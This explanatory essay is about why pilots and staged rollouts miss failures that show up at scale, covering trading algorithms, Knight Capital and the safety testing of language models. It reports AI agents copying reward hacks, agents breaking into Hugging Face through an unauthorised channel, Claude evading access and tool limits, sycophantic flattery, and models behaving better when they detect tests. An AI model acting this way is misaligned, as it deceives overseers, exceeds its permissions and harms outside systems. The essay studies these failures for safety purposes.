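When several trading algorithms learn in the same market, they may all make more money than a test of one algorithm would predict. Suppose two traders know an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit either buys raises the price by $1. If each buys 4 units, the price rises by $8, and each earns 4 × $4 = $16. Neither can do better by changing only its own order. If both hold back and buy 3 units each, the price rises by $6, and each earns 3 × $6 = $18. But holding back is hard to sustain, because either trader could then switch to 4.5 units and earn $20.25, leaving the other with $13.50.

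*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a more complicated market of this kind. The traders used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term profit of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every trade. They could not communicate, and each tried only to maximize its own profit.

When others did little random trading, the algorithms learned to hold back and earned about 10 percent more than they would have under normal competition. This gain was roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could earn. If the price moved much further than expected, the algorithms traded aggressively for about two periods, which lowered everyone's profit, and then held back again. Dou and colleagues interpret the aggressive trading as a punishment that discourages cheating. When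 they hid the previous price from the algorithms, the extra profit disappeared.

With a lot of random trading, the algorithms could no longer use prices to detect cheating, but they still earned more than under competition because of a mistake in learning. A large order loses heavily if random buying pushes the price up at the same time. The algorithm then gives large orders a low value and rarely tries them again, so it never corrects for the bad luck. The greedy recommender that abandoned a good cleaning company after one bad rating made the same mistake, which reduced the platform's results. The traders all profit from the mistake because they all make it, and their smaller orders move the price less.

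A firm that tested one of these algorithms against ordinary competitors would therefore underestimate its profit in a market full of similar algorithms. It would also miss the harm to other investors, who pay for the extra profit and face less accurate prices. Dou says in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* that this risk appears only when one looks at how several AI traders interact, rather than at a single trader.

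These simulations differ greatly from real trading. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle, and in the main experiments they were all identical. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of research on the related problem of algorithms that set shop prices, found little evidence that Q-learning is widely used for pricing. It also describes a study in which collusion broke down when algorithms moved from training to the market.

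The problem can still arise when learning is slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that margins at German petrol stations rose gradually over a couple of years. A three-month trial might have ended before margins had changed much, even if every station had taken part.

Some critics also object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, points out that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say their algorithms have no agreement, communication or intent. This is a good reason to be careful about accusing anyone of wrongdoing, but it doesn't change the simulated profits or who pays for them.

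A different objection concerns punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning algorithms in a standard simulation of competing sellers. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but the study found no sign that the threat of punishment kept them there. Prices dropped after a disturbance and then returned, which looked like retaliation at first but not after further checks.

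That study tested sellers in one simulated market, so it doesn't refute the findings about traders, but it does weaken the case for interpreting a burst of aggressive trading as punishment. Removing the previous price showed that the traders needed it to keep their extra profit, but not that they used it to deter one another. A regulator can monitor high profits or prices without knowing whether traders punish one another, but a rule against retaliation would achieve little if they don't.

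### Knight Capital's unfinished rollout

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a mistake in installing new software. The software, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It handled about 1 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

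Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. From 27 July, it installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

The missed server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On seven servers, this setting activated the new function, but on the eighth it activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

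When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty function. They led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, nearly 19,000 trades per order. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The router was therefore losing money partly because its own trades moved prices against it.

The rollout was staged, reaching more servers at each step, but the stages offered little protection. The exchange's programme had not yet started, so the servers had no live orders of the new type to process between stages, and all of them were first tested under real conditions on the same morning.

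Knight made things worse when it tried to return to the earlier version. Its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Customers' orders still carried the reused setting, so those servers started running Power Peg too. Reverting the code would have been safe only if Knight had also blocked the new orders or changed the setting.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router.

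According to the SEC, having a second person check the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset financial limits.

The damage came from a fault in the router, not from an optimizer finding a harmful way to raise its score. But a faulty optimizer with the same market access could have done as much damage, and a successful pilot of the new code would not have tested a server that lacked it.

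### Limits before an algorithm goes live

The European Union requires firms to limit an algorithm's reach before they deploy it. Article 8 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which began to apply in January 2018, covers "controlled deployment". A firm must set limits in advance on:

- the number of financial instruments that the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
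- the size of the positions that the strategy can build up
- the number of trading venues to which it sends orders

These limits turn an algorithm's first live use into something like a pilot. The firm in the earlier example might allow its algorithm to trade one stock on one exchange, with orders of up to $500,000 and a total position of up to $2 million. If a fault made the algorithm keep buying, it would reach the position limit after four full-sized orders. But the limit would stop it only if the software enforced the limit automatically, as Knight's $2 million limit shows.

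Article 8 leaves the figures to the firm and sets no schedule for raising them. A firm that goes from $500,000 orders to $20 million ones still has to predict how its costs will grow, and the results of the smaller orders aren't enough to predict this. It could learn more by increasing the size in several steps and comparing the measured impact with the square-root law at each step.

The limits also apply to each firm separately. If ten firms each stayed under a limit of 1 percent of a stock's daily volume, together they could still try to sell almost 10 percent of that volume on the same afternoon.

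## What appears only across billions of queries or many AI agents?

The developer of a popular AI model has less control over scale than a trading firm, which can keep its orders small if larger ones would lose money. People send language models billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands. A failure too rare to appear in the test can still happen many times a day after release, even if nobody adapts to the model and no query affects another.

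### Ten thousand tests without a failure

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that fails at rate r passes them all with probability (1 − r)^10,000. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the developer can't rule out at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − r)^10,000 = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.0003

If a pilot runs 10,000 queries without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion queries. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n, so it would take about three billion tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a billion.

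The true rate may be far below the limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 trials of a model typically produce no failures, "but zero is not a rate". A developer has to observe some failures to measure a rate. About 25 failures give an estimate with a standard error of 20 percent, so measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 that precisely takes about 250,000 trials.

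### Why real queries are harder

The 3/n limit applies only if the tests are a random sample of what users will send. If a developer writes 100 questions and asks each one 100 times, and failures depend mainly on the question, the 10,000 tests are closer to 100 independent tests. The limit on the share of questions that cause failures is then about 3 percent.

Asking each question only once has the opposite weakness, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once.

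The wording of a request also made a large difference. For one request, the researchers estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million tries. They then had another model reword the request in 25 ordinary ways, and the worst version had a 19 percent probability of producing a harmful answer.

A rare type of query can account for most of the risk. For example, a model might fail on half of the queries of one unusual type and never on anything else. If that type makes up 1 in 100,000 queries, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. A billion queries would contain about 10,000 of them and produce about 5,000 failures. Running more tests won't help if testers never think to include this type of query.

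One remedy is to test new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. This also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI can count the bad replies to forecast how common they will be after release, then check the forecast once the model is in use.

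The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix.

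Tests that use real conversations can still miss rare failures if the sample is too small. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of it appearing at least once is about 10 percent.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only pass or fail discards information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to forecast failures. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Queries with elicitation probabilities of 0.1 percent and 0.0001 percent will both almost always pass a single test, but the first is a thousand times as likely to produce the behaviour each time it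 is asked.

The more queries people send, the riskier the riskiest one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern once they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of S falls roughly in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line. With 1,000 test queries, those ten scores run from the top 1 percent of queries to the top 0.1 percent. Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.01 percent at the top 1 percent mark and 0.1 percent at the top 0.1 percent mark. The score then rises by about 0.29 each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

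| Number of queries | Score that one query is expected to exceed | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% | Forecast |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly have passed every time. By this line, the worst of a million queries would probably produce the behaviour about once in 18 tries.

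Jones and colleagues also forecast how many queries exceed a chosen level of risk, and the chance of at least one failure across all queries. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. A million queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure will produce about ten failures.

Jones and colleagues justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this scale. They support that choice by analogy with how models improve with more training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

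### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested Claude models from Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating answers.

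Forecasts made from 900 queries for the riskiest of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sizes of test and deployment, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts outside the factor of ten therefore missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even the large misses were small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

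A model can give the same information in many ways, so a particular sentence is a poor measure of harm. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment, sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key piece of information. In cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50 percent but some deployment query did, the forecast predicted this 75 percent of the time.

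The researchers also tested whether models would choose to seek power, resist being shut down or copy themselves elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the assistants questions with two options, one of them misaligned. Forecasts of the highest probability that an assistant would choose the misaligned option were off by 5 percentage points on average. A model's answer to such a question may differ from what it would do during a real task.

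In all these experiments, the deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries means extending the line to a deployment a million times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking it directly would cost too much. In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew as the forecasts extended to larger deployments.

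### What would break the line

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecast. The tail of the scores must stay close to a straight line up to deployment scale, and the test must include the kinds of queries that will be riskiest in deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion queries will contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores would then come from ordinary queries and could not be used to predict the dangerous ones.

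Jones and colleagues tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times larger than the test set. So forecasts can fail well within the range they studied.

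Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its worst failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. But in a game where a model had to protect a password, an early version of the training improved the forecast while raising the highest chance of a leak from 11 percent to over 50 percent. The researchers then added limits to reduce the risk that the training would make failures more likely.

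Small samples can also make a meaningless pattern look convincing. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the tails of a model's toxicity scores with and without random noise in its input. With 2,000 prompts, the tails appeared to have clearly different shapes, and the fitted curves passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about 30 times smaller. The smaller sample had only 100 scores in the tail, and Jones and colleagues use ten for their forecasts.

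Angell and colleagues improve the measurement used in the forecast. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model answers harmfully 20 percent of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model, and it measures harmful answers in general instead of one fixed sentence. But it requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers only made forecasts for sets of new queries about twice as large as the test set.

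### When one agent's failure causes others

These forecasts treat each query as separate. But AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, increasingly work in groups and read one another's output. One agent's failure can then change how often the others fail, an effect called interference.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a particular test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the problem.

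Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of their earlier submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in that record, 94 percent went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In a team of 16 agents who ignored one another and cheated at the solo rate, about one would cheat. If one agent's cheat were accepted and the other 15 saw it and cheated at the 94 percent rate, about 15 of the 16 would cheat.

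Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. This suggests that agents learn how to cheat from the example, as well as taking its acceptance as permission. A colleague's warning worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat, but once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning.

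Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels showing what the system had accepted. Each network started with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Vaid didn't randomly assign cheating neighbours in later rounds, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments that changed only the shared record.

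The spread had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. About 80 percent of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a test that honest work couldn't pass. Agents given achievable tasks would have less reason to copy a cheat.

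In a Google DeepMind experiment, a cheat arose without anyone planting it. Import AI (2026) describes how 100 agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grading. The cheat spread through a shared library of successful solutions, although some agents objected. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems less than an hour and a half after it started. The minority of agents that cheated made the results for those problems worthless.

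### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

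OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigated, and that about 700 joined the attack. Together, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

These figures don't show how many agents misbehaved because of the message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the 700 might therefore have misbehaved without it. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling which agents saw a cheat, but they involved much less serious misconduct.

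Testing one agent at a time could have shown whether it looked for ways to cheat or tried to get around its access limits. A tester could also have shown it messages from a fictional colleague and measured how often it went along with them. But even knowing that rate exactly wouldn't be enough to predict how far the behaviour would spread, because that also depends on how many agents see it.

Suppose an agent copies 30 percent of the cheats it sees. If two other agents read each submission, each cheat leads to 0.6 new ones on average, and the spread dies out after about 2.5 cheats in total. If six agents read each submission, each cheat leads to 1.8 new ones on average, and cheating grows until few agents are left to copy it. A test of a single agent would measure a 30 percent copying rate in both cases.

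Testing one agent also couldn't have shown whether agents would find a way to communicate or what they could achieve together, and testing a small group might not have either. If one agent in 1,000 would open a forbidden channel on its own, a group of ten has a 1 percent chance of including such an agent, and a group of 1,200 has a 70 percent chance.

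## What have AI labs' staged rollouts caught and missed?

No single test covers everything that could go wrong with an AI model, so developers use staged rollouts, in which they release a new model to more people at each step and decide each time whether to continue. The early stages have caught some serious problems, but in April 2025 they missed a fault in ChatGPT that became obvious within three days of release.

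### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Mowshowitz recalls in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI didn't know what unlimited text on demand would do to various systems. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but Mowshowitz thinks the concern was reasonable at the time.

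At each step, OpenAI released a larger model rather than giving more people access. Anyone could download the small version in February. Nine months without apparent trouble gave only weak evidence about the full model, because larger models can do things that smaller ones never do, as with the simulated cars that stopped on the ramp. The delay did give other researchers time to study the smaller versions. But OpenAI couldn't have rolled back any release, because it couldn't delete the copies people had downloaded.

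### The stages today

Most leading models now run on their developers' servers, so developers can control who uses them and withdraw them later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks for a ChatGPT update. The model first answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also talk to it at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly cover harm by malicious users. For the most advanced models, red teams (people who try to provoke dangerous behaviour) also look for new risks. Finally, a small number of users try the model in an A/B test.

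The use of models as agents has added other stages to rollouts. Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks, also cover pilot use, monitoring of its own staff's use, and a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Some models then go to selected partners before they are released to the public.

| Stage | Who or what it samples | What it measures | What stays invisible |
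|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Questions the developer chose | Ability, refusals, known kinds of misbehaviour | Problems nobody wrote a test for |
| Expert testing | A few specialists | Weaknesses, tone, judgement | Ordinary users' reactions; rare failures |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Behaviour on long, real tasks | Uses that staff have no reason to try |
| Selected partners | Approved organizations | Usefulness; obstacles to legitimate work | The general public; most attackers |
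| Small user experiment | A small share of ordinary users | Ratings, preferences, usage | Slow effects; anything without a measure |
| General release | Everyone, including attackers | Complaints, new uses, new attacks | Harm that users don't notice or report |
| Monitoring | Recorded activity | Misuse and known faults | Harm outside the recorded conversations |

Each stage usually reaches more people than the last, but its users don't necessarily represent the public better. A company's engineers and a bank's security team both use models in unusual ways, so going from 1,000 engineers to 20 banks changes the kind of user as well as the number.

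### Restricted first releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to a group of organizations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, mainly because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Mowshowitz argues that a wide release would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software.

Less than three months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When the classifiers detected a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answered instead. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of these safeguards.

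Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards, and found none. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The outsiders' result is encouraging, but a popular model might face more than 1,000 hours of attacks on its first day.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but even a low rate can mean that nearly all interventions are mistakes. If they intervened in 40,000 of a million sessions, and only 100 of the million involved attempted misuse, at least 39,900 of the interventions, or 99.75 percent, would be false alarms.

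Partners who use Mythos face fewer safeguards than the public does, so their experience reveals little about these false alarms. Anthropic reduced the false alarms after the public release. Its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update that substantially reduced them in biology, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version after Fable 5, reports fewer than Fable 5 had at launch.

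Anthropic has kept the split. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Fable is open to all eligible users (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026).

OpenAI also began with a restricted release for GPT-5.6 in June 2026, at the US government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies took part, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that in the same month, Anthropic had to take its newest models offline under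 a government order it disputed. It later restored them.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the preview would test whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. A preview with twenty companies can show whether legitimate users can still do common tasks, but it would probably miss a problem that affects one company in 1,000. Those twenty companies were also less likely than the public to include anyone planning an attack.

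### Problems that limited use revealed

Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, a team spent 24 hours looking for signs of misalignment. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, describes about 12 kinds of assessment running in parallel. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviour, which came to light only during monitored use by staff.

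IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a likely reason, which is that the behaviour that worried Anthropic came from long tasks with network access, and these are hard to reproduce in a short test. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic described the final model as "greatly improved", although it hadn't entirely ruled out reckless and deceptive behaviour. Internal use therefore gave the company a chance to fix problems before any partner received the model.

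In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of problem:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

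Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact from these cases, but some involved US government websites. Even when a rollout stage is internal, meaning that only staff give the model instructions, the model may still be able to reach the whole internet.

Risk can begin before release, because a model with internet access can affect outside systems even when it has no users. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites that attack as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge in pre-release testing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now arise earlier, during development.

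### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes rate agreeable answers highly, so the new reward probably made sycophancy worse. The model's memory of a user also made it worse in some cases, although OpenAI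 had no evidence of a broad effect.

Three individually harmless changes can cause harm when combined. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 4 points more than a flattering one, and each change gives the flattering answer an extra 1.5 points. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 2.5 points, and with any two, it leads by 1. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.5 and training starts to favour it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

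The combined model then went through the usual checks, where its offline results generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

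The update's numbers were favourable, but the testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

Staff monitored the response over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. It took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

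### Was scale the cause?

The fault didn't depend on how many people had the update, so the users in the small experiment presumably received the same kind of flattery as everyone else later. OpenAI measured their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. Flattery can improve all of these measures, and none of them identifies it. Testing ten times as many users would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model.

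OpenAI used the ratings as a reward in training and again as evidence in the A/B test, so the test partly checked whether training had raised the score it was meant to raise. A separate measure of flattery would have been more informative, even with a small sample. Suppose the old model flattered people in 2 percent of its answers and the new one in 10 percent. Reviewers who read 500 answers from each would find about 10 flattering answers from the old model and 50 from the new one, a difference far too large to be chance.

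Seattle made the same kind of mistake on Mercer Street when it measured drivers' travel times but not pedestrians' waits. Both pilots included enough people to reveal the problem, but the evaluators measured something else.

The length of the test probably mattered more than the number of users. OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy praise at first and distrust it a few days later, just as Google's users slowly learned to ignore bad advertisements. A longer experiment could have measured this change without including more people.

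Scale made the consequences worse, because a service with 500 million users reaches far more people who are about to make a dangerous decision than a small experiment does. The large release may also have helped OpenAI notice the problem, because many more people could complain.

### Which reforms followed?

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, improve its other tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add an "alpha" phase for volunteers. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Its first account had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose from several personalities.

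OpenAI has kept some of these promises. In August 2025, its system card for GPT-5 reported results for sycophancy, and ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities. More recently, OpenAI has substantially improved its offline tests by replaying real conversations with an unreleased model. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

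The participants in the limited preview of GPT-5.6 were approved companies, so it wasn't the alpha phase with public volunteers that OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's most important promise, to stop a launch when testers are uneasy but the numbers look good, is hard for outsiders to check, because the public may never hear about a model that OpenAI held back.

### Models that recognize tests

A traffic signal controller responds differently in a pilot than in a full deployment only if its detectors pick up a difference, but a language model may also detect that it is being tested from the wording of a task, such as an improbably convenient password or a company with no history. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the developer's tests will make it look safer than it is.

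Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind AISI's findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

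The 96 percent figure makes it unsafe to assume that the model took these tests for ordinary work. But it doesn't mean that the model concluded it was in a test that often, or that it changed its behaviour when it did. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, since the model might wonder whether it is being tested just as often during ordinary tasks.

To correct a test result, a developer needs to know how often the model believes it is being tested, both during testing and in real use, and how much that belief changes its behaviour. One informal experiment gives an idea of how large this change can be. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's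 only from 57 to 53 percent.

Suppose a model cheats at Fable 5.2's two rates, and believes it is in a test during 90 percent of test runs but only 10 percent of real tasks:

Cheating in tests = 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%

Cheating in real use = 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 34% = 31.3%

The tests would understate the problem by a factor of about three, and running more of them wouldn't help. But peralice calls the findings very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, using the line that had seemed most likely to produce a change. On a more ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway.

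Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines a score in the Mythos 5.2 system card. For this score, an AI judge uses readings of the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without such estimates, nobody can use the 43 percent to adjust the other results.

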